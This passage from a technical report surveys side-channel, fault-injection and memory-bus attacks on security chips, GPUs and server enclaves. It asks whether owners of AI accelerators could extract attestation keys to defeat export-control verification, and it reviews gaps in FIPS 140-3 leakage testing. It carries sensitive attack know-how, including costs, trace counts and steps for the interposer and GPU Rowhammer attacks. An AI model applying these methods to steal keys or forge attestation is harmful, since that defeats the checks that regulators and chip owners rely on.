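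Some flaws can be exploited without timing data. *TPMScan* (2024), a large survey of TPMs, found that anyone with nine signatures from certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM could calculate the private key. A firmware update doesn't fix signatures that already exist. This kind of flaw would be particularly awkward for attestation, because the verifier routinely collects signed reports. A regulator could calculate the chip's key and forge reports in its name, so an owner accused of cheating could plausibly blame the regulator.

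If accelerators had a timing flaw like the one in TPM-Fail, an owner with 2,400 of them could run the attack software on all the servers at once, so extracting every key might take no longer than extracting one.

### Power measurements made by software

Power analysis doesn't always require a probe, because circuits on some chips can measure the chip's own supply voltage. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Gnad and colleagues on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure. Cloud providers may let several customers share one. The team built a voltage sensor in one customer's part of the chip and ran correlation analysis on AES running in another part. They recovered about half the key bytes from up to 100,000 traces, which took less than three hours to collect.

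The survey also covers an attack by O'Flynn and Dewar on TrustZone-M, a trusted execution environment for small processors. Their program ran outside the protected area, requested encryptions inside it, and recorded the supply voltage during each one with the chip's own measuring circuit. Researchers have used the power meters in larger processors in a similar way. According to *A Remote Side-Channel Attack on Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, a manufacturer's mitigation that adds random noise to the meter reduced one attack's accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.7%.

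Built-in meters are usually slower and coarser than laboratory equipment. They matter most when the attacker can't touch the machine, as when one cloud customer spies on another. An accelerator's owner can use a probe if the built-in meter isn't good enough.

### Keys recovered with a probe

The Google Titan Security Key is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when logging in. *A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomne and Roche, 2021) describes how to recover a private key from the device's NXP chip by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions during about 6,000 signatures. The method was first developed on a smart card with a related NXP chip, where it took 4,000 signatures. An attacker would need a victim's Titan for around ten hours and could then make a working copy of the key for one online account.

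The equipment cost about €12,000, according to slides by Roche. The related NXP card had a 2015 Common Criteria certificate at EAL5+. The attack damaged the chip's package, which the researchers had to open to get the antenna close enough. The device still worked afterwards, so a remote verifier would have noticed nothing, but an inspector who looked inside could have seen the damage.

PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys* reports Google's response that the attack did not materially weaken Titan's protection against remote attackers. This is a fair response for a login key, since most people worry about criminals who run fake websites and never hold their device. But protection against remote attackers doesn't help someone relying on a key that the attacker owns.

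Three years later Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, an electromagnetic attack on Infineon security chips. To sign, a chip has to divide by k, which in this kind of arithmetic takes a special procedure. The number of steps in Infineon's version depended on the value it was processing, and a recording showed those steps. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists two Yubico products as vulnerable: the YubiKey 5, a login key, and the YubiHSM 2, which stores keys for servers. It describes the necessary equipment as expensive. Roche's *EUCLEAK* associates devices of this class with AVA_VAN 5, the highest grade of attack testing in Common Criteria.

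*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced EUCLEAK, which is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the skill of one laboratory. According to Kondziela, Infineon quickly corrected its code. Yubico released fixes in firmware 5.7.0 for the YubiKey and 2.4.0 for the YubiHSM. But customers can't update the firmware on a YubiKey, so YubiKeys sold with earlier versions remain vulnerable.

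A chip that passes a timing test may still leak badly to someone with an electromagnetic probe. NXP and Infineon chips both did well in the timing tests of 2019. Jancar's slides on *Minerva* list cards from each company with no leak. Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM took varying times to sign, but they found no pattern they could exploit. They measured only the total time for each signature, while a coil near the chip can show individual steps.

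Nuvoton's TPMs have a similar history. In 2019 Moghimi and colleagues tested TPMs from four makers and found that only the Nuvoton model signed in constant time with ECDSA. *TPMScan* later found timing leaks in several other Nuvoton TPMs. Nuvoton's advisory *SA-002* covers a timing leak of signature keys in its NPCT75x chips, which the company fixed in firmware 7.2.2.0. In May 2026 MITRE's *CVE-2026-6923* recorded a physical side-channel attack on the NPCT7xx family that affects every version below 7.2.4.0, including the one with the timing fix.

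Robin Muller and Roman Korkikian of uSec found the newer flaw. *Practical Side-Channel Key Extraction From a TPM*, Cyberedio's description of a training session led by Korkikian, doesn't name the chip but almost certainly concerns the same attack. Korkikian used power-measuring equipment that cost about $2,000 to recover the key from a TPM certified to resist physical attack, even though the chip performed some operations in random order to confuse attackers. He didn't modify the device or trigger its tamper detection, and the attack left no trace.

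The stolen key was for Diffie-Hellman exchanges rather than signing, so the case is less direct evidence about attestation. In these exchanges, the chip repeatedly applies the same private number to values the other party supplies, which makes an attack easier than in signing, where k changes every time. But an elliptic-curve chip needs much the same multiplication for both, so a leak in one is a reason to examine the other.

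Probes also work on chips far more complicated than a TPM. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) found weaknesses in ECDSA software on modern smartphones and recommended that every phone include an independently certified security chip. Titan and EUCLEAK showed that certification does not guarantee security, but a certified chip may still be an improvement on unprotected software.

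The equipment costs between $2,000 and €12,000, which is little compared with the price of a shipment of AI chips. Fault injection can cost much more. *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, by the wallet maker Ledger's Donjon team, describes an attack on a payment-style card with a Samsung chip certified at EAL6+ and puts the equipment cost at around $250,000. In either case, skilled labour probably costs more than the equipment, especially for the first chip of a given type. Attackers often practise on a device whose key they already know, as Moghimi and colleagues did, but an H100 owner doesn't know the key in any of his chips. Once he has extracted one key, he can practise on that chip before attacking the rest.

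These flaws have low severity scores in the public register. The Nuvoton flaw scores 3.8 out of 10, and Minerva scored 1.2 on an older version of the scale. The scores are low partly because both attacks require access to the device, and the Nuvoton attack also requires high privileges on the computer and a difficult procedure. An accelerator's owner already has that access and those privileges.

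## Attacks measured on GPUs and on the processors they depend on

Most of the secrets researchers have extracted from GPUs are the keys of programs running on the GPU or information about another customer's work, neither of which is related to attestation. The attacks that come closest to an accelerator's attestation key targeted the Intel and AMD server processors that an H100 relies on for confidential computing.

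### Keys of programs running on the GPU

Some customers use GPUs to encrypt data with AES. AES programs commonly look up values in tables, and in the cipher's last round the position of each lookup depends on a byte of the key. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and each thread usually encrypts its own block, so a single instruction can start 32 lookups. The instruction finishes sooner when those lookups fall close together in memory than when they are scattered.

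*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) describes how earlier researchers used timing to attack encryption on GPUs. The attacker records the encrypted output and the time each batch takes, then runs correlation analysis on each key byte, predicting how scattered the memory lookups would have been instead of how much power the chip would have drawn. This method alone no longer works on recent GPUs, whose caches are laid out differently, but later attackers recovered full keys on them by also using the delay when data aren't in the cache.

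Han and Talbot found two more timing leaks and tested them on NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100. The first comes from the fast memory in each GPU core, which is divided into 32 banks. Lookups that need different words from the same bank have to queue, and each extra place in the queue adds exactly two clock cycles on the H100. The second comes from the step in which the core checks whether its cache already holds the data. Either leak alone was enough to recover a complete 128-bit AES key. Han and Talbot needed no equipment, but they timed the encryption program directly, which gives cleaner measurements than another customer would normally get.

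This method doesn't reach the H100's attestation key. The chip signs its reports on one of its small security processors, while the leaks are in the cores that do the AI arithmetic.

Power and electromagnetic measurements are harder on a GPU than on a smart card. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out that thousands of threads run at once and their signals overlap, and that researchers have reported signal-to-noise ratios below 0.001 even on small devices. But the rule of thumb for trace counts suggests that such a weak signal isn't much protection. A ratio of 0.001 limits the correlation for the right guess to about 0.03, the square root of the ratio, so the attacker needs roughly 28,000 traces. At the assumed rate of one report per second, an H100 would sign that many reports in under eight hours. An owner can also leave the AI cores idle while the chip signs,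 which removes most of the overlapping threads.

An attacker can also get a program's key by corrupting memory. Reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can make bits flip in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. They attacked the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use:

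1. They found a place in memory where a bit would flip, and made the driver put one of their own program's page tables there.
2. They flipped a bit in that table, so that one entry pointed to a different part of memory, and repeated this until the entry pointed to memory they controlled.
3. They freed that memory and made the driver put a second page table in it. Their program could now rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

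With this access, Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer. They also stole secret keys from a program that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, while it took turns with theirs on the GPU. The attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU, but the card's error correction has to be off. Two cloud providers had it off by default on cards of this kind, which it can slow by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid them a $600 bounty.

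GPUBreach is a fault attack, so it does not show that GPUs leak keys through power or emissions. It stole keys from ordinary GPU memory, whereas the H100's identity key is stored in fuses that, according to NVIDIA's patents, only one security processor can read. When Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the kind of memory in an H100, although NVIDIA's notice suggests that the H100's generation may be affected. A successful attack might undermine attestation without access to the key, because the chip fingerprints its firmware as it starts and a report signed later might not show that an attacker had since corrupted the memory.

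### Leaks between customers

Cloud providers often rent out the GPUs in one server to different customers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer on one GPU can learn about work on another, even with no direct link between the two. Both GPUs reach the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly times reads of their own data. These reads slow down when the other GPU transfers data to or from many pages of memory, by about 80 nanoseconds in one test.

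Song and colleagues used the length of these slowdowns to estimate how long a neighbouring language model's answers were. Their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could often tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are short. The full attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, and it didn't work against a production system that moved its data in short bursts. A provider can nearly eliminate the signal by putting customers on separate memory controllers.

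Two cooperating programs could also use the slowdowns to send each other 20 bits a second. At that rate, a 384-bit private key, the size of the H100's identity key, would take about 20 seconds to send, but the sender would need to already have the key.

Faster channels exist inside a single GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied the GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. A provider can divide this GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share a limited set of counters that track how often the GPU uses each region of the server's memory. One program can fill the counters and another can detect the effect, letting programs in separate partitions exchange about 8,500 bits a second. A related leak let a spy identify the language model a neighbour was running and estimate the length of the text it was processing,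 with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words).

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share its NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that the attack doesn't require customers to share the connection. NVIDIA's view is reasonable for keys, since the attack didn't recover any, but less convincing for a hospital that wants to keep its use of a model private. The smuggler has little use for any of these leaks, because he owns the whole server and shares it with no other users.

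### Reading the server's memory traffic

The H100's confidential mode relies on the server's main processor, so a customer needs two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. In autumn 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on the processor's side: Battering RAM, TEE.fail and WireTap, which was used against Secret Network's test network. All three tap the connection between the processor and its memory.

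Server memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and record all the data that passes through. The processor encrypts this data deterministically, so the same value written to the same address looks the same every time. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel's earlier method for desktop machines didn't have this weakness. Intel changed the method when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

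TEE.fail exploits this while the processor signs a report. Signing involves multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by a secret random number k. To save time, the program prepares a table with an entry for every possible group of, say, four bits, then fetches the matching entry for each group in k. The attacker builds a dictionary of the sixteen entries in encrypted form, matches each fetch against it, and recovers all 64 groups of a 256-bit k. The attacker can then calculate the private key from that single signature. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the attack relies on the encrypted data and not on variations in timing.

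Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They contrast this with a figure of about $170,000 from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That earlier attack only observed which addresses the processor was using. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an accelerator's owner already has, to steer the right data to the tapped module. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quoting press coverage, gives the attack's duration as three minutes.

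WireTap was an earlier version of TEE.fail by much the same team. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap was specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to later Xeons with DDR5. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses an interposer that cost less than €50. The interposer actively manipulates the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace.

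### What the stolen processor keys allow

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys, from a server that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not recover AMD's own attestation key.

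The difference probably comes from where each company does its signing. Intel signs in protected software on the main cores, and that software's data pass through the server's memory. AMD signs on a separate security processor with its own memory inside the chip, where an interposer can't reach it. The H100 also signs on a small dedicated processor, so in this respect it is closer to AMD's design.

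TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation without extracting a GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues ran a GPU workload without protection and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer. Normally, the software in the virtual machine would request the report from its own GPU, and the processor's attestation would show that this software was genuine. With a forged processor report, an attacker can run any software, including software that presents a report from another computer's GPU. Intel's verification service collects evidence from the processor and the GPU independently, so two valid reports don't by themselves prove that the two chips are in the same server.

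If a regulator wants to know whether a particular H100 still exists and runs approved firmware, it needs the GPU's own report. TEE.fail doesn't allow the owner to forge that report, but the owner could pass the request on to a GPU in another country. If the regulator wants to know what software is using the chip, for example to check that nobody is training a prohibited model, it needs the processor's report as well, which an owner with a $1,000 interposer can forge.

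Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside the protection they offer. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel says an integrity mode on newer Xeons adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the mode checks for altered data, and TEE.fail reads data without altering it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors, so servers that use them will stay vulnerable.

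The companies' position makes sense for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's physical security and worries about hackers. Since the disclosure, some services that can't rely on that security have started checking that a processor is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. A regulator could do the same, but would first need reliable evidence of where the chips are, which attestation was supposed to help provide.

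### Faults and flaws in AMD's secure processor

AMD's secure processor is the closest equivalent to an accelerator's root of trust that researchers have examined in depth. This small processor sits inside a much larger chip, checks firmware at start-up, and derives attestation keys from a secret stored in fuses.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a fault injection attack on AMD's Secure Processor. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage while the processor's permanent start-up code was checking whether a public key belonged to AMD. With the right timing, the code accepted the researchers' key. The processor then ran their firmware, which read out the attestation secrets. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations then on sale that supported AMD's confidential computing, and needed only a microcontroller costing about $30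 and a $12 programmer. As proof, the researchers signed their paper's title with the stolen keys, and anyone could check the signatures against public keys from AMD's servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

AMD had recently added a safeguard against the theft of keys through old firmware. Each chip has a secret seed and derives a different attestation key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions. Hashing is infeasible to reverse, so an attacker who steals the value for an old version can't compute the value for a newer one. But an attacker with the seed can derive the keys for every version, and the voltage attack gave the researchers what they needed to derive them.

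Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processors. They ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a firmware decryption flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing. One of their two methods exploited this to burn in their own public key, so the chip would accept malicious firmware presented as a newer version. The other used a side channel to reveal the seed one bit at a time.

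AMD asked for the first flaw to be kept confidential until 12 May 2026 and issued a security notice. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, reports that AMD has patched the vulnerability that gave attackers access. A patch can't protect a seed that someone has already copied, because the seed is permanently stored in the fuses.

| Attack | Processors | Access | Equipment cost | What the attacker gets |
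|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, third generation | Memory slot | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers | Memory slot | Under €50 | Protected data and, on Intel, attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Later Intel Xeons, AMD Zen 5 | Memory slot and operating system | Under $1,000 | Key behind Intel's attestation; program keys on AMD |
| Voltage fault | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Circuit board | About $42 | AMD attestation keys |
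| Seed extraction | AMD Zen 3 (Milan) | Administrator, no physical access | None | Seed for all the chip's AMD attestation keys |

The AMD cases are a warning for accelerators because the H100 also derives its attestation key from a fused secret and its firmware. An attacker who could run code on the engine that reads the fuses wouldn't have to collect traces, so even perfect protection against power analysis wouldn't stop the attack.

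### Memory inside the GPU package

An interposer won't fit between an H100 and its own memory because there is no slot or socket between them. Nertney notes that the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are in a single package. An attacker would have to open the package and probe dense wiring under several protective layers, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The packaging matters because the GPU needs its code and data unencrypted in that memory while it works, so an attacker who reached the wires might be able to read the data directly, without a dictionary.

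Data that leave the package are easier to intercept. NVIDIA encrypts traffic between the H100 and the server with a value that changes for every message, so the same data look different each time and a dictionary of ciphertexts would be useless. Nertney's paper also set the goal that interposers on the server's DDR memory should not be able to leak data. NVIDIA depends on Intel's and AMD's encryption for this, and TEE.fail showed that the goal hasn't been met. In one multi-GPU mode, the links between GPUs aren't encrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this but argues that an attacker may struggle to get equipment that can decode NVIDIA's proprietary link. This difficulty would probably deter a dishonest technician more than a government.

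The package protects much less against the attacks that worked on security chips. The signing engine draws its power from outside the package, and its magnetic field extends beyond the casing. A large package may blur these signals, but no published measurements show by how much.

### The accelerator's own attestation key

Nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts the attestation or identity key from an H100 or any other AI accelerator. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, and Gu and colleagues' overview of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, which includes electromagnetic ones, doesn't mention any. Older work, or work that appeared only at a specialist conference, could be missing from both.

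This absence is weak evidence that the keys are safe. An H100 is expensive to experiment on, NVIDIA keeps most of its design private, and an academic who wants to defeat confidential computing can use a cheap interposer on the server instead. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its promises, which gives researchers less reason to try them. Smugglers and intelligence agencies have the strongest motive, but they wouldn't publish a success. Flaws can also take a long time to surface. Shen and Qin's attack appeared about five years after AMD disclosed the bug it started from.

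Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a skilled laboratory could extract the key. Suppose also that, if extraction is possible, there is a 30% chance that someone would have published the attack by now. The lack of a publication should then lower the regulator's estimate from 50% to about 41%. If the chance of publication were 80%, the estimate would fall to about 17%, but 30% seems more realistic given the obstacles to research on these chips. A starting estimate of 50% is not especially pessimistic, since many certified security chips with much the same job have leaked their keys.

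## What FIPS 140-3 requires at each security level

FIPS 140-3 has an area for non-invasive security, but NIST hasn't approved a test for leakage, so no module currently has to pass one, even at Level 4. NIST's first draft of the standard was more specific about side channels than the version laboratories use today.

### Five levels in the 2007 draft

The first standard in the series, FIPS 140-1, appeared in 1994 with four security levels and eleven areas of requirements. FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001 and put power analysis and timing attacks in a catch-all area called "mitigation of other attacks", where vendors only had to describe the defences they chose to claim. In July 2007 NIST published a draft of FIPS 140-3 that added a fifth level and a separate area for non-invasive attacks.

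NIST's 2007 draft named four attacks: timing analysis, simple power analysis, differential power analysis and electromagnetic analysis. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads a secret more or less directly from one or a few traces. Differential power analysis compares many traces statistically, and correlation analysis is a refinement of it.

Levels 1 and 2 required no protection against non-invasive attacks. Level 3 required protection against timing analysis, Level 4 added simple and differential power analysis, and Level 5 added electromagnetic attacks. Protection against any other non-invasive attack was optional at every level.

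This order makes sense if NIST expected timing attacks to be the easiest and electromagnetic attacks the hardest. Timing attacks can work over a network, so they seem a reasonable place to start. But the attacks on Google's Titan key and Infineon's chips both used electromagnetic emissions, and the equipment for Titan was fairly cheap. A Level 4 module under the 2007 scheme could have resisted power analysis and still leaked its key through electromagnetic emissions. The scheme would also have missed some timing leaks. The STMicroelectronics TPM that leaked its key in 2019 had a Level 2 certificate, and the draft required no protection against timing attacks at that level.

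The draft also didn't specify how many traces an attacker should need or how a laboratory should decide whether a module passed. At Level 3 and above, it required the module to protect its secrets and the vendor to document the techniques used. Most countermeasures increase the number of traces an attack needs without making it impossible, so two laboratories could have reached opposite verdicts on the same chip.

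NIST was far more precise about physical protection. At Level 3, for example, ventilation holes needed at least one 90-degree bend or a solid obstruction to prevent undetected probing. At Level 5, the module had to be opaque to X-rays.

The physical requirements also depend on the module's form. At Level 4, a circuit board or a box needs an envelope that detects cutting or drilling and triggers the module to erase its keys. A single chip can qualify with a hard coating that would probably destroy the chip if someone tried to remove it. The coating would hinder an attacker trying to probe the chip with needles, but emissions can pass through it.

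At Level 4, the draft gave the vendor two ways to address abnormal temperatures and voltages. The vendor could build in sensors that shut the module down or erased its keys, or could have a laboratory test the module outside its normal range. The laboratory changed the voltage gradually, but the fault injection attack on AMD's secure processor used a very brief drop in voltage, so passing the test would have been weak evidence of resistance to that kind of attack.

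### From the drafts to the 2019 standard

In December 2009 NIST published a revised draft, which went back to four levels and kept the non-invasive requirements for the higher ones. The draft never took effect as a US standard, but much of it went into ISO/IEC 19790:2012. In 2019 NIST adopted that international standard as the technical content of FIPS 140-3, and also adopted its companion, ISO/IEC 24759, which specifies how laboratories check each requirement.

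The table compares the present requirements with the non-invasive requirements of the 2007 draft.

| Level | Physical security now | Non-invasive security in the 2007 draft | Non-invasive security now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None | Document any protections, with evidence that they work |
| 2 | Adds an opaque covering and tamper evidence | None | Same as Level 1 |
| 3 | Adds a strong enclosure or hard coating, erasure of keys when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing for abnormal temperature and voltage | Protection against timing analysis | Pass approved tests for Level 3 (none exist) |
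| 4 | Adds an envelope that detects penetration, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against fault injection | Adds protection against power analysis | Pass approved tests for Level 4 (none exist) |
| 5 | No such level | Adds protection against electromagnetic attacks | No such level |

Some physical protections moved down a level between the 2007 draft and the final text. A module now needs protection or testing for abnormal temperature and voltage at Level 3 instead of Level 4. Defences against deliberately induced faults moved from Level 5 to Level 4.

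The 2007 draft's non-invasive requirements named an attack for each level. The ISO text instead refers to Annex F for approved "test metrics", and allows a national programme to replace the annex with its own document. A test metric is a rule for turning a laboratory's measurements into a pass or a fail. For example, a metric might require that the laboratory find no detectable leakage in a set number of traces.

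In principle this was an improvement, because laboratories would have had a common pass mark and NIST could have updated it as attacks got better without rewriting the standard. But the requirement at Levels 3 and 4 would have no practical effect until somebody supplied the metrics.

### What Levels 1 and 2 require

At Levels 1 and 2, a vendor that has built in protection against the listed attacks has to document each technique and provide evidence that it works. The laboratory doesn't have to measure the module's leakage against a pass mark. A vendor with no such protections can mark the area "N/A".

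FIPS 140-3 does not require every module to pass side-channel tests, as the "N/A" on the Go Cryptographic Module's Level 1 certificate shows. Some vendors' guides claim that it does, even at Level 1. The vendors may have confused a requirement to document protections with a requirement to have them. A buyer who believed these guides would wrongly assume that a laboratory had checked every certified chip for leaks.

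### The missing test metrics

NIST adapts ISO/IEC 24759 for its own programme through the SP 800-140 series, in which parts A to F each cover one annex of the ISO standard. Part F, issued in March 2020 as *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), was meant to supply the metrics for non-invasive attacks.

Despite its title, the publication didn't give laboratories metrics they could use. Schaffer (2021) published a draft revision under the same title in August and invited comments until 20 September. On 21 January 2025, NIST added a note that it was still developing the document. The note gives no reason for the delay and no completion date.

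When NIST released the draft of part F, it also released draft revisions of parts C and D, which list approved algorithms and approved ways of generating and exchanging keys. Parts C and D have since reached a second revision, while part F hasn't completed its first. The delay therefore seems specific to non-invasive testing, possibly because a leakage test, unlike a check that an algorithm gives the right answer, requires a judgement about how much effort an attacker will make. There is an international standard for leakage tests, ISO/IEC 17825, but the CMVP hasn't approved it for this purpose.

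The CMVP also publishes implementation guidance, which tells vendors and laboratories how to interpret the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists 26 updates between the first release in September 2020 and 20 November 2026. Guidance items take their numbers from the sections of the standard, and none of the updates contains an item numbered 8, the section on non-invasive security.

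The most relevant item is 12.A, on mitigation of other attacks, which the CMVP issued in May 2021 and which the list shows as unchanged since. Under 12.A, vendors are to treat non-invasive protections as part of that area until the requirements of SP 800-140F exist. This is similar to FIPS 140-2, under which vendors described the side-channel defences they wanted to claim.

In April 2026 the CMVP added the key-derivation step of SPDM, the protocol that opens a session with an H100, to the list of components that laboratories can test separately. Laboratories can now check that a chip derives the right session keys, but they still have no approved way to check whether the chip leaks them.

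NIST certified a cryptographic engine from Nuvoton's NPCT7xx family of TPMs on 5 March 2026. Two months later, a physical side-channel attack on the same family appeared in the public register of vulnerabilities. NIST's list doesn't show which firmware version the certificate covers, so NIST may have certified a corrected version. But the FIPS process would not have required the laboratory to look for the leak that the attack exploits.

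### The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790

ISO/IEC published a new edition of 19790 in 2025, but it has not yet affected US and Canadian certificates. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition, and the CMVP has not announced a move to the new one in any guidance update up to November 2026. A vendor's claim of conformity with the 2025 edition is separate from a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

Adopting the new edition wouldn't necessarily fill the gap in testing either. The CMVP has replaced the ISO annex on test metrics with SP 800-140F, so it would still have to finish that document or approve metrics from elsewhere.

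### A Level 3 certificate without a leakage test

Entrust's nShield 5s is a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them for other computers. It comes as a card that plugs into a server, as some H100s do. Its main purpose is to protect keys, so it would be an obvious candidate for side-channel testing.

A security policy is the public document in which a vendor describes what its certificate covers. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) lists the card at Level 3 both overall and for physical security. It marks non-invasive security "N/A", and the section on that area contains only the words "Not applicable".

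Mitigation of other attacks is also "N/A". Guidance item 12.A puts side-channel protections in that area, so Entrust hasn't claimed any for this certificate. The card may still have some, since a vendor can include countermeasures without asking a laboratory to consider them. A buyer would have to ask Entrust or rely on other tests to find out.

Hard, opaque epoxy covers the card's circuits, and Entrust tells customers to inspect it for damage every month. The card shuts down if its temperature falls to 2°C or reaches 95°C, or if its supply voltage leaves the 8–14.5 volt range. Its certified boundary follows the heat sink and the outer edge of the epoxy.

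These measures would make the chips difficult to reach with a needle. But the card draws power from the server, and an attacker can measure the current on the supply line without touching the epoxy. The monthly inspection wouldn't reveal this. Whether the attacker could recover a key depends on the countermeasures inside, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The nShield also has a service similar to attestation, which signs a statement about the module's current configuration using a private key stored on the card. A Level 3 certificate can therefore cover a device that signs reports about itself without any approved test of whether the signing key leaks. An export-control rule requiring Level 3 certificates for accelerators would lead to stronger enclosures and automatic erasure of keys, but would provide no assurance about side channels.

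### The H100's certificate

NVIDIA received the H100's Level 2 certificate on 28 July 2026, nearly four years after it began shipping the chip. NIST lists the module as hardware.

A module's overall level is the lowest level it receives in any applicable area. The H100 must therefore be at Level 2 or higher for physical security, which means it has an opaque covering and some form of tamper evidence. Individual areas can be rated higher. Apple, for example, labels some of its certified key stores "SL2/PHY3", for Level 2 overall and Level 3 in physical security.

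The H100's entry for non-invasive security is probably "N/A", given how the CMVP handles the area, though it could be a level if NVIDIA documented some protections. Neither entry would mean that a laboratory had measured leakage from the attestation key against an approved limit.

The overall level doesn't determine whether the certified boundary surrounds only the GPU package or the whole circuit board, and a Level 2 certificate is possible with either. If the boundary surrounds only the package, the tamper evidence covers only the package, and an owner could solder a probe to the board without disturbing anything NIST has certified.

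A regulator would also need to know whether the certificate covers the keys that matter for attestation. A module's security policy lists its secrets and the services that use them. Entrust's policy, for example, includes the key that signs statements about the module's configuration. For the H100, a regulator should look there for both the attestation key and the device identity key. A certificate that covered only the encryption of customers' data would be much less useful for export controls.

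A certificate applies to specific versions of hardware and firmware. A verifier can compare the firmware version in a chip's report with the version in the certificate, but this doesn't help if someone has extracted the identity key.

The certificate-tracking site sec-certs keeps old copies of the CMVP's list of modules under test, and the H100 appears in its 2025 copy, *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. The dates of the other entries suggest that NVIDIA had put the H100 on the list by about September of that year, so the chip probably spent at least ten months between listing and certification. By then NVIDIA was already selling Blackwell, the next generation. A rule that allowed exports only of certified accelerators could therefore hold up new chips for much of their commercial life, unless vendors started the process before launch.

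### Vera and other processors

NVIDIA's other entry on NIST's list is the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module. Vera is NVIDIA's newer data-centre processor, which works alongside its GPUs. The certificate appears, from the module's name, to cover a security controller inside Vera, so it is not evidence about the GPUs.

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module shows how it moved through the CMVP's review. It entered the fee-payment stage on 21 August 2026, joined the queue for review four days later, and came under review on 16 September. NIST issued the certificate on 23 November, 94 days after the first of these dates. This doesn't include the laboratory's testing, which comes before the CMVP's review.

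AMD has certificates for the cryptographic coprocessors in Genoa and Turin, two recent generations of its server processors that an H100's confidential mode can rely on.

| Module | Type of product | Certificate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | AI accelerator | 5446 | 28 July 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | Part of a server processor | 5600 | 23 November 2026 |
| AMD "Turin" coprocessor | Part of a server processor | 5085 | 22 October 2025 |
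| AMD "Genoa" coprocessor | Part of a server processor | 4941 | 15 January 2025 |
| Entrust nShield 5s | Hardware security module | 4745 and 5329 | 31 July 2024 and 15 June 2026 |

Turin belongs to AMD's Zen 5 generation, one of the targets of TEE.fail. That attack took place outside the NIST-certified coprocessor, so it doesn't contradict the certificate. But a customer who saw "FIPS 140-3" in a description of the server might reasonably have expected the certificate to cover more of it.

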